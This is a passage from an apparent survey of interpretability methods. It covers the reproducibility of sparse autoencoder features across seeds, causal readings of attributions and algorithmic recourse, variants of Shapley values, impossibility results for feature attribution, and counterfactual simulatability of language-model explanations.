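The best-known measurements are from Paulo and Belrose (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched entries across the two dictionaries, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted an entry as shared only if both matches gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 30% of entries were shared in dictionaries of 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in dictionaries of about 33,000 entries on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

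Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of entries found in just one dictionary. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a typical dictionary's entries still appeared in no other dictionary. Some of these had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another run responded to something unrelated. A single run therefore misses some interpretable entries.

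Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and as more entries could be active at once, and rose with longer training. Very small dictionaries can be much more reliable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that an average of 93.3% of entries matched across five runs with 15-entry dictionaries.

Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU designs agreed more across seeds than TopK designs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found the same for GPT-2 dictionaries of 16,384 entries. They call an entry stable if a similar one appears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%.

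| Design | Active entries | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each entry) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU dictionaries were the most reliable but reconstructed the activations least accurately.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report the opposite ranking. On Pythia 160M, TopK had an average matched similarity of 0.80, higher than the ReLU design. They had tuned each design for the highest agreement, and their ReLU dictionary contained more rarely active entries, which lower the average. Even within the TopK dictionary, the average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest entries and 0.96 for the most common. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, note this conflict and relay a suggestion that differing numbers of dead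 entries, which never activate, may explain part of it. The ranking thus seems to depend on tuning and on which entries the researcher counts.

The 0.80 is also consistent with the 30% for Llama. A pair with a similarity of 0.6 gets partial credit in the average but is a failure in the count, and Song and colleagues used a smaller model and a dictionary one-eighth the size.

### Unstable entries that share a subspace

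An entry that does not recur may be noise, or it may be one of several ways to divide the same region, like the entries of A and B. To tell these apart, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds. They estimated how often each entry reappears by finding its most similar counterpart in every other run. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many entries recurred almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

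Individually, the unstable entries mattered less than the stable ones. They were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable entries, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments or punctuation. To compensate for the difference in activity, the researchers deleted four times as many unstable entries as stable ones. Deleting the unstable entries still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much less.

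However, the unstable entries spanned similar subspaces across runs. The main directions of one run's unstable entries accounted for most of the variation among another run's. The researchers showed how this can happen using artificial activations built from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly on every run. Entries for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs found similar subspaces.

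The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the evidence from the artificial example. In GPT-2, the unstable entries spread over the equivalent of about 60% of the available dimensions, far more than the two dimensions of a plane. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results support one mechanism for instability but don't prove that it produces every unstable entry.

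Longer training does not remove the instability, as the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Most of the stable entries disappeared when a copy with random weights replaced GPT-2, so the agreement between runs does not come only from how autoencoders train. Automatic descriptions of the random network's entries could still score highly, so checking whether an entry is stable requires a second run even when its description is convincing.

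Curved structures may also explain instability. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a loop. Several dictionary entries can cover a loop, each responding to one stretch, and another training run may divide it at different points. Bhalla and colleagues describe the results as "different but equally valid decompositions".

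### Training changes that raise agreement

Allowing negative coefficients removes the ambiguity between A and B, since b₂ is a₁ with its sign reversed. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this change on Pythia 160M, keeping the 40 coefficients with the largest absolute values. Average similarity between dictionaries, ignoring signs, rose from 0.813 to 0.873, while reconstruction error rose from 0.166 to 0.177.

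They also measured whether two runs used the same entries for the same activation. On average, the overlap was equivalent to about 23 of the 40 active entries with ordinary TopK and 31 with negative coefficients. This needs a separate check because two encoders can use identical dictionaries differently. For example, if a dictionary contained all six directions from A and B, one encoder could write (1, 0) as a₁ and another as b₁ + b₃. Better reconstruction doesn't ensure better agreement either. The variant with the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia, 0.148, had less similar dictionaries than ordinary TopK and less overlap in the entries it used.

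*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) constrains the encoder. If an activation consists of exactly one dictionary entry, the encoder should give that entry a coefficient of 1. Ignoring the bias terms, this requires the entry's encoder and decoder weights to have an inner product of 1. Ordinary training does not constrain this product, and for many entries it ends up near zero. Fixing it at 1 made dictionaries more similar across seeds on Gemma 2 2B and almost eliminated dead entries. The tests covered only two families of models.

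Gerasimov and colleagues raised agreement between dictionaries by pooling the entries from several runs, removing near-duplicates, and starting a new dictionary from the entries that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. The drawback is that this method requires training several dictionaries to get one.

### When agreement comes from a shared start

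The apparent reliability of archetypal sparse autoencoders, which Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, had little to do with the method's design. Each dictionary entry is a weighted average of representative data points, with at most a small correction. In their experiments, different runs began with the same points and the same weights, so the dictionaries were identical before training.

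Brzozowski and Chung separated the effect of the design from the effect of the shared start. The table gives the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between matched entries, so lower values mean closer agreement.

| Design and starting dictionary | Image model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
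| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

When runs started from the same dictionary, the ordinary design's runs agreed more closely than the archetypal design's. When the researchers started the archetypal runs from different random dictionaries, the distance between runs had fallen to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK. The archetypal constraint therefore slowed convergence in this test, though the researchers did not try other settings.

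Stability here means that training runs agree at the end, while stabilization means that runs with different starts move towards each other. Only stabilization suggests that the activations determine the learned dictionary. Giving every run the same start makes the result repeatable but no less arbitrary, as fixing the random seed does in LIME.

The same issue may affect a study of how much training data a dictionary needs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 2% of entries matched under the strict rule that Paulo and Belrose used. At 50 million tokens, 29% matched. In two of the paper's three example matches, the entry has the same position in both dictionaries.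 With at least 16,384 positions, this would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same weights. If they did, independent runs might agree even less.

### Predicting stable entries from one run

Training several dictionaries to find the stable entries takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could predict the stable entries from one run. They trained three TopK autoencoders on Pythia 70M and labelled an entry stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither. They then fitted a simple classifier to six statistics from a single run, such as how often an entry is active and how much worse the reconstruction is without it.

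The classifier ranked a random stable entry above a random unstable one 86.9% of the time. Activation frequency alone gave the correct ranking 61.0% of the time. The best single predictor, at 81.6%, was crowding, an entry's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. More crowded entries were more stable. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to offer more interchangeable directions.

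A crowded entry might match an entry in the other dictionary only because it has a better chance of lying near one, even if the two do different jobs. To check, Lim and colleagues compared when matched entries were active. The typical correlation between an entry and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The matches therefore seem genuine, but the check covered only stable entries, so it does not refute the idea that unstable entries share a subspace.

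The classifier still needs labels from several runs of at least one model. Once fitted on Pythia 70M, it worked almost as well on larger Pythia models as classifiers fitted to those models. On GPT-2, it scored 77.2% with the statistics rescaled to GPT-2's range, but 41.4%, worse than guessing, without rescaling. It also left out entries that recurred in only one of the two other runs, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

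### What a dictionary allows a researcher to claim

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features that the model truly uses. On this view, two dictionaries can differ without either being wrong, just as two maps can have different grid lines. A researcher can still report how accurately a dictionary reconstructs the activations, which texts activate an entry, and how changing that entry affects the model's output.

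On the pragmatic view, a concept's absence from a dictionary does not show that the model lacks it. If an auditor finds no entry for deception, a dictionary trained with another seed might still contain one. The number of entries on a topic also does not show how many concepts the model has. Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement is unrealistic, but argue that even a pragmatic description is more useful when it is stable, since researchers can then reuse their labels instead of interpreting every new dictionary from scratch.

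A realist view holds that the network has its own features and that a good dictionary should find them. Nelson and colleagues argue that if there is a true mechanism and two autoencoders uncover different candidates for it, the candidates "surely cannot both be correct". This goes too far in the example of the plane, where two different accounts can both be accurate. Suppose that the next layer uses only the first coordinate of the activation. At (1, 0), a₁ accounts for the whole effect of 1.00 under A, while b₁ and b₃ account for 0.50 each under B. These accounts conflict only if each researcher also claims that their own entries are the units in which the network computes.

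The network may use an entry even if that entry does not recur across runs. The training objective depends only on the activations, not on what later layers do with them, so some runs could learn B even if a later layer responds specifically to a₁.

The best support for the realist view comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). It proves that if every activation is an exact sum of at most K entries from some dictionary, then under certain conditions no other dictionary of the same size has this property. One condition is that no combination of up to 2K entries cancels out or nearly cancels out. Another is that the activations include a wide variety of combinations of entries. In the plane, A fails the first condition when K is 2, because a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0, but meets it when K is 1. That is why A became the better dictionary when the autoencoder could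 use only one entry at a time.

The theory also predicts that larger dictionaries keep the most common entries of smaller ones. In tests on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the entries in a 4,096-entry dictionary had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 entries. Between dictionaries trained on different data, 26% to 59% of entries matched. These results are compatible with the low agreement on Llama, because 70% of the small dictionary is only about 2% of the largest one. They suggest that a core of common entries is reproducible, but give little evidence about the other 98% of the largest dictionary.

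A dictionary entry must recur across training runs to support the claim that it is one of the network's own features, but recurrence is not sufficient evidence. Two runs may produce the same entry because they share an initialization, or because both pick up a pattern in the activations that later layers do not use. Good benchmark scores do not settle the question either, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that dictionaries whose random entries had been only minimally adjusted could reconstruct activations about as well as fully trained ones. If the same entry recurs from independent initializations, a researcher can call it a candidate feature and test it by intervening on the network. If only the subspace recurs, the claim must be about the subspace. For example, the evidence might show that a network represents the days of the week in a certain plane, but not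 that one direction in that plane is its feature for Tuesday.

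## Causality: what an explanation predicts about changes to the input

Doshi-Velez and Kim define causality as the requirement that a predicted change happens "in the real system". For an explainer, the real system could be the AI model or the part of the world that the model describes. If it is the model, an explanation passes if editing an input changes the model's output as predicted. If it is the world, the explanation passes if changing the thing itself, such as a person's income, changes the real outcome as predicted. Both readings apply to attributions, explanations in words and claims about a network's internal parts.

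### Editing the record and changing the world

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) uses a loan example that shows how far the readings can diverge. A model grants a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times her bank balance reaches $225,000. She earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, so her score is $200,000. If someone edits only the salary field, it has to rise to $100,000. But if people in her position save 30% of their salary, actually earning $10,000 more also raises her balance by $3,000, which adds another $15,000 to the score. A salary of $85,000 is then enough. The explanation "each extra dollar of salary adds one dollar to the score" is therefore correct only for edits to the salary field, since each extra dollar she actually earns adds $2.50.

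Side effects can also cancel the benefit of a change. In another of their examples, a farming team wants a higher rice yield, and an explanation suggests moving the paddy uphill. The air gets about 1°C colder for every 100 metres of altitude, so the move may not improve the predicted yield. Karimi and colleagues prove that following such a suggestion is guaranteed to produce the suggested input only if the changed features do not affect any others. In the loan example, the bank balance affects no other feature, so the advice to save another $5,000 works as stated.

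The bank still cannot tell from any of this whether the applicant will repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who opens dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. This improves the model's output without improving the person's ability to repay. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes such advice as a recommendation to fool the predictor. The loan example therefore involves three different predictions.

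| Change | Outcome to predict | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the salary field | The model's output | The model |
| Earn a higher salary | The model's output | The model, and how salary affects the other features |
| Earn a higher salary | Repayment | How salary affects repayment |

*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) separates advice to applicants from audits of the model, and argues that advice should include only actions that improve both the prediction and the real outcome. An auditor also has good reason to want a list of actions that improve only the prediction, because if dummy accounts improve an applicant's prediction, the model has a fault the bank should fix.

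Advice that works only on the model may also stop working. If many applicants open dummy accounts, the accounts no longer predict repayment, and the bank will retrain its model. Avasarala and colleagues look for a stable scoring rule, one that the bank would learn again from applicants who had followed advice based on it. They prove that repeated retraining gets close to such a rule if applicants respond weakly enough to the advice. Their applicants are simpler than real ones, because a linear score and quadratic costs give everyone the same advice. If the bank minimises squared error and its score includes an adjustable constant, it could absorb the resulting uniform shift in applicants by changing only the constant.

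### What each attribution predicts

If we read an attribution as a claim about the model, anyone who can run the model can test it. The table shows such a test for max at (1.00, 0.99), using Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0).

| Edit | Actual change in output | Gradient, extended linearly | Shapley values, read as removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to 0.995 | −0.005 | −0.005 | No prediction |
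| x1 to 0 | −0.01 | −1.00 | −0.505 |
| x2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.495 |
| Both to 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The gradient describes the effect of small changes, and it is exact until x1 falls to 0.99, below which x2 determines the output. The prediction of −1.00 for removing x1 is wrong because it extends the slope far beyond that point.

The Shapley value of 0.505 for x1 averages the drops caused by setting x1 to zero, which are 0.01 with x2 still in place and 1.00 with x2 already at zero. An experimenter could confirm this by tossing a coin before each trial to decide whether to set x2 to zero first, then recording the further drop when x1 is set to zero. The mean drop over many trials would approach 0.505, though each trial would give either 0.01 or 1.00. The Shapley value therefore correctly predicts the mean result of this experiment, but few users have this experiment in mind when they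 read it.

The plain removal effect shows what happens when one input alone disappears. It is 0.01 for x1 and 0 for x2. The two effects add up to only 0.01, although the output is 1.00, because each input is an almost perfect substitute for the other. Shapley values do add up to the output here, but only because they include cases in which the substitute is missing.

### Breaking or keeping correlations

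When SHAP fills in a removed feature from real records instead of a fixed baseline, it can choose the records in two ways, which give different answers when features are correlated. Let S be the set of features whose values are known. The average output given those values is

- interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where the other features come from randomly chosen records;
- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where they come only from records that share the known values.

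The Shapley values then follow from v in the usual way. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions of v agree only when the features are independent.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with the model f = x1. The two features are always equal, with both 0 in half of the records and both 1 in the other half. The averages at the input (1, 1) are as follows.

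| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of x1 and x2** | **0.5 and 0** | **0.25 and 0.25** |

The conditional version gives x2 half of the credit, even though the model ignores x2, because knowing x2 reveals x1. Changing x2 would not change the model's output, so the conditional values are misleading if they are read as a description of the model.

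Janzing and colleagues justify the interventional version by distinguishing a person's real features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Real income may affect real savings, but typing a new number into the income field does not change the savings field. Predicting the effect of an edit therefore requires knowing only that the inputs cause the output. The original SHAP paper instead defined Shapley values with the conditional version and used the interventional version as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right one, and that researchers who tried to improve the approximation made SHAP worse.

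The best case for the conditional version comes from people who care more about the data than about one model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared the two versions in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. They then used the activity levels of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, and fitted a sparse linear model. Here the conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes. A sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, so an explanation that is true to the model misses genes that affect the response.

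The loan result was almost certain in advance. For a linear model, the interventional Shapley value of a feature is

φ = β(x − μ),

where β is the feature's weight and μ is its average. Setting the feature to its average changes the output by exactly −φ, so the test measured the quantity that the interventional ranking already used. Janzing and colleagues' own experiments have the same weakness, since they take β(x − μ) as the correct answer. Both sets of experiments illustrate the argument for the interventional version but add little independent support.

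Conditional values are not causal in the gene example either, because they spread credit over correlated genes whether or not those genes affect the response, just as they gave credit to x2. The resulting ranking is still useful for choosing which genes to test next, as Chen and colleagues propose. They also tried a different linear model, the elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. Its interventional values recovered the true genes about as well, and fitting it took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

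Conditional values can also help an auditor look for proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index, but body mass index still received some credit under conditional values because it was correlated with features the model did use. If the omitted feature were race, this would be a warning that the model might be using race indirectly.

The choice between interventional and conditional values also affects reliability. In the earlier example of retraining, f = x1 and g = x2 made the same predictions on every record. Their interventional values differ, but their conditional values are identical, because conditional values depend only on a model's predictions on data that can occur. Conditional explanations are therefore stable under that kind of retraining, but they don't show which database the current model uses.

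### Shapley values that need a causal graph

Neither version predicts what happens when someone acts in the world, because that depends on which features cause which. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, therefore use a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. They define

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

where "do" means that someone sets the features in S, rather than observing them. The change then spreads to any features that those in S affect, but not back to their causes.

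Suppose a model takes season and temperature as inputs but predicts bike rentals from temperature alone, adding ten rentals for each degree above the annual average of 12°C. Winter days average 4°C and autumn days average 14°C. On a 13°C day, the model predicts ten rentals above average in either season. Different types of Shapley values divide those ten rentals between season and temperature as follows.

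| Version | Winter day: season, temperature | Autumn day: season, temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0, +10 | 0, +10 |
| Causal | −40, +50 | +10, 0 |
| Asymmetric causal | −80, +90 | +20, −10 |

Heskes and colleagues object that the interventional values are the same on both days. People explain an event by comparing it with what is normal in the circumstances, and 13°C is warm for winter but slightly cool for autumn. Causal Shapley values reflect this because setting the season changes the expected temperature. But an auditor who reads the season's winter value of −40 as evidence that the model uses the season would be wrong, since editing the season field has no effect. Heskes and colleagues address this by splitting each value into a direct and an indirect effect. For the season in winter, these are 0 and −40.

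The asymmetric version considers only orders in which causes come before their effects, so the season is credited with all of its indirect effect. An odd flaw of this version is that its values can change even when the data and the model don't. For example, if a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is true, each feature gets 0.25 when the output is 1. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second in the causal graph changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 0.5.

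Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to both versions in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. The asymmetric version gives a cause no credit for interacting with its effects. The ordinary causal version sets an effect to its observed value without its cause, for example by giving a day its winter temperature without setting the season to winter. Their method, DAG-SHAP, gives credit to the arrows of the graph instead of the features. They report that it is the only method with all four properties they consider essential, but a user who does not need all four has less reason to prefer it.

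Conditional values can be badly wrong about the world even when the model is perfect. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) uses the example of a blood glucose test for diabetes on patients who have eaten breakfast. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes. An ideal model gives the following probabilities.

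| Patient | Glucose | Carbohydrate | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 140 | 60 g | 93% |
| After editing the carbohydrate field | 140 | 110 g | 0.5% |
| After really eating 50 g more | 160 | 110 g | 93% |

The model correctly lowers the probability in the second row, because a large breakfast accounts for the high reading. For that record, the conditional Shapley value of carbohydrate is −0.30. A bigger breakfast also raises glucose, leaves the model's output unchanged, and has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes, but someone could easily mistake the negative value for a benefit of eating more.

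Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley values are always zero for carbohydrate in this example. They are computed by observing the feature of interest but setting the other features by intervention, which removes the misleading association between breakfast and diabetes. Glucose still has a nonzero value because it is informative about diabetes. That is useful to a doctor making a diagnosis, but it does not mean that lowering a patient's glucose would cure the disease.

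Do-Shapley values are more suitable for questions about treatment. They replace the model's output in Heskes and colleagues' formula with the real outcome Y. In the diabetes example, both features get zero because neither causes the disease. Causal Shapley values explain the model's output, so they credit glucose, which the model uses. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) treats "causal Shapley value" as another name for the do-Shapley value, but the two differ in this example.

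All these variants depend on having the right causal graph. *Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the graph from the data with the PC algorithm, a standard method that infers arrows from patterns of statistical independence. But data alone cannot always determine the graph. Heskes and colleagues construct four causal structures for two features that produce exactly the same data, including one in which the first feature causes the second and one in which the second causes the first. Choosing between such structures requires outside knowledge, such as the fact that seasons change the temperature and not the reverse.

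### Inputs that could never occur

Computing interventional Shapley values breaks the correlations between features, which creates records unlike any in the data. When x1 and x2 are always equal, the calculation still runs the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1). Training included no such inputs, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary.

A model's behavior on inputs that never occur can dominate its explanation. Suppose x1 and x2 are binary features that are equal in every real record, and both are 1 in half of the records. Let h = x1 + 10·x1·(1 − x2). The extra term is zero whenever the features are equal, so h equals x1 on every real record. But h is 11 at (1, 0), an input that never occurs. At the input (1, 1), the interventional Shapley values of x1 and x2 are 3 and −2.5 for h, compared with 0.5 and 0 for a model that simply outputs x1. A user who sees the values for h will think that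 x2 strongly lowers the output, even though the two models give the same output on every real record.

One reply is that the explanation is correct because h does respond to x2. This matters if typing errors, faulty sensors or deliberate attacks can send impossible records to the model. If one database wrongly changes the input to (1, 0), the output of h jumps from 1 to 11, and an engineer would want to know about that. But the warning would distract somebody who wants to know how the model treats ordinary customers.

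Conditional values avoid the problem and give 0.25 for each feature of h. But they again give credit to unused features, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that they require conditional averages that are hard to estimate. With many features, few or no records will share all the known values, so the user needs a second statistical model to fill in the rest, and that model's errors become part of the explanation.

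*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) combines the interventional and conditional values. Heskes and colleagues' division into direct and indirect effects can do something similar for conditional values. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the 0.25 for x2 splits into a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 0.25, which shows that the credit comes entirely from the correlation. This makes the credit for unused features less misleading, though the user must still estimate the conditional averages.

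An analyst could also describe the data with independent features. The two versions then agree, and any combination of values is realistic. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* suggests this as future work. In the loan example, the analyst could replace the bank balance with the part that salary does not account for. This seems practical for two columns in a table but much harder for the pixels of a photograph.

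Methods that suggest what applicants could change can exclude unrealistic records. Karimi and colleagues describe plausibility constraints that require the altered input to lie where the data are reasonably dense. They ensure that someone like the altered applicant could exist, but not that the real applicant could become that person.

### What attributions cannot reveal about a model

Even when the question is about the model and the inputs are realistic, an attribution may not contain what a user wants to know. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a strong result of this kind for attributions that are both complete and linear. Complete attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's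 attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The user wants to tell apart two ways in which the output might respond when feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value. For example, the output might rise or fall with the feature. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Some of the baseline lies outside that range, but within the values that the feature can take.
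- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either response inside the range with simple straight-line behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Let specificity be the probability that the user correctly recognises the first response, and sensitivity the probability of correctly recognising the second, each for the worst-case model. Then any rule based on a complete and linear attribution satisfies

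specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Somebody who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which is already the best possible trade-off.

For example, if a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires the attribution to be f(1) − f(0). The attribution therefore contains no information about the slope of f at 1.

| Model | f(0) | f(0.5) | f(1) | Attribution | Effect of raising x slightly from 1 |
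|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | −4 | Output rises |

Each model follows straight lines between these points and continues in the same direction beyond 1. A and B have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways, while A and C respond identically but have very different attributions. The argument extends to many features by linearity, because a model may depend on feature j alone.

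The theorem rules out certain inferences from complete and linear attributions when the user knows nothing else about the model. If the user knows that the model is linear, the attribution β(x − μ) reveals the weight β exactly, provided that x differs from μ. Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

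Bilodeau and colleagues contrast these methods with the gradient, which they say always detects whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes. As printed, their proposition uses one size of change for all models, but no single size works for every differentiable model. At (1.00, 0.99), max(x1, x2) has the same gradient as the function x1, but raising x2 by 0.02 changes only max. However small the change, another model could bend even closer to the input. The claim is true if "small enough" can depend on the model, but then the user has to know where the model bends.

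Worst-case models may be rare, so the analysis also covered the average case. For models of the form ax^n − x with a random coefficient a, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagreed with the sign of the slope with a probability between 25% and 50%. The published conditions for this result are again incomplete. It holds when the baseline averages zero, but with n = 2 and a fixed baseline of 0.87, the signs disagree only about 1% of the time.

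Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks trained on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. They then checked how well attributions predicted whether raising the feature was better than lowering it and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

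The test of direction was harsh on SHAP because it treated a larger attribution as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. In a linear model, SHAP's attribution is β(x − μ), so a feature with a positive weight and a below-average value gets a negative attribution, even though raising it would raise the output. The rule can therefore give the wrong direction even when SHAP has captured the model's weights perfectly. Dividing each attribution by x − μ would have been fairer. Still, Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because it matches how other researchers use attributions, so the poor results are a reasonable warning about that practice.

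Their alternative is to test the model directly. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, a user can try random values of that feature and see if the output changes. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the user wants a 90% chance of detecting a change of 0.01 in the output when the input may move by 0.05. Their formula requires five runs of the model for one feature. For ten features that may change together, it requires about 20,000, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct testing is easy for a specific question, such as what happens to max when x1 becomes zero, but an open-ended search can take many runs. A rejected applicant who has a letter from the bank but no access to the model cannot test it.

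### Sufficient and necessary causes

Some recent methods replace attributions with statements about when an output occurs. They use the probability of necessity and sufficiency, a measure from Judea Pearl's work on causality. For a yes-or-no cause, it is the probability that the outcome would occur with the cause but not without it. Earlier methods applied this measure to single features, words or parts of a graph.

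Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, apply it to whole regions. Their method, SNRE, searches for a region A of inputs and a region B of outputs such that the output falls in B when, and only when, the input is in A. The score of a pair is

P(f(X) in B | X in A) × P(f(X) not in B | X not in A).

Suppose the inputs of max are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and B contains outputs of at least 0.5. The region x1 ≥ 0.5 is sufficient, since it guarantees such an output. But it is not necessary, because x2 still brings the output to at least 0.5 half of the time when x1 is below 0.5. Its score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The region where x1 or x2 is at least 0.5 scores 1. Unlike any of the attributions of max, this region shows how the inputs can substitute for each other.

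For any fixed B, the set of all inputs that lead to B is a perfect region, but for a neural network it is usually too complicated to read. SNRE therefore restricts A to simple shapes and a few features, even though this lowers the score. The score compares two independently drawn records, one from inside A and one from outside. A high score means that the two groups usually get different outputs, but it doesn't show that a particular applicant's output would change if she moved from one group to the other.

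Chen, Liang and colleagues explicitly adopt the model reading and treat the inputs as causes that have no causes of their own. They also draw every test input from the data, which avoids impossible records. These two choices conflict when features are correlated. In the earlier example, f = x1. If x1 and x2 are always equal, every record with x2 = 1 has an output of 1 and every other record has an output of 0, so the region x2 = 1 gets a perfect score even though the model ignores x2. To find the mistake, a researcher would have to change x2 without changing x1, which means running the model on an input that never occurs in the data.

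## Testing verbal explanations by what they predict

If a bank gives low income as its reason for refusing a loan, the applicant can infer that a higher income might have changed the decision. Explanations in words therefore imply predictions too, but a reader has to work them out before anyone can test them. Counterfactual simulatability measures how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs for altered inputs. For a language model that explains its own answers, the full test has five steps:

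1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A person or another language model writes an altered question.
3. An observer sees the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, and predicts how the model will answer the altered one.
4. The observer reads the explanation and predicts again.
5. The experimenter runs the model on the altered question and checks both predictions.

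Observers can often guess the new answer without any explanation, so the explanation gets credit only for the gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Do dolphins swim?" and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect the model to answer "yes" to "Do starfish swim?" If it answers "no", its explanation has misled the reader, even though "no" is correct.

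To turn this into a score, suppose the observer knows some biology and also gets questions about sharks and mussels. Two models give the same answer and explanation about dolphins. Model A answers the new questions correctly, while model B answers "yes" for every aquatic animal.

| Altered question | Prediction without explanation | Prediction with explanation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
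| Do sharks swim? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do starfish swim? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do mussels swim? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

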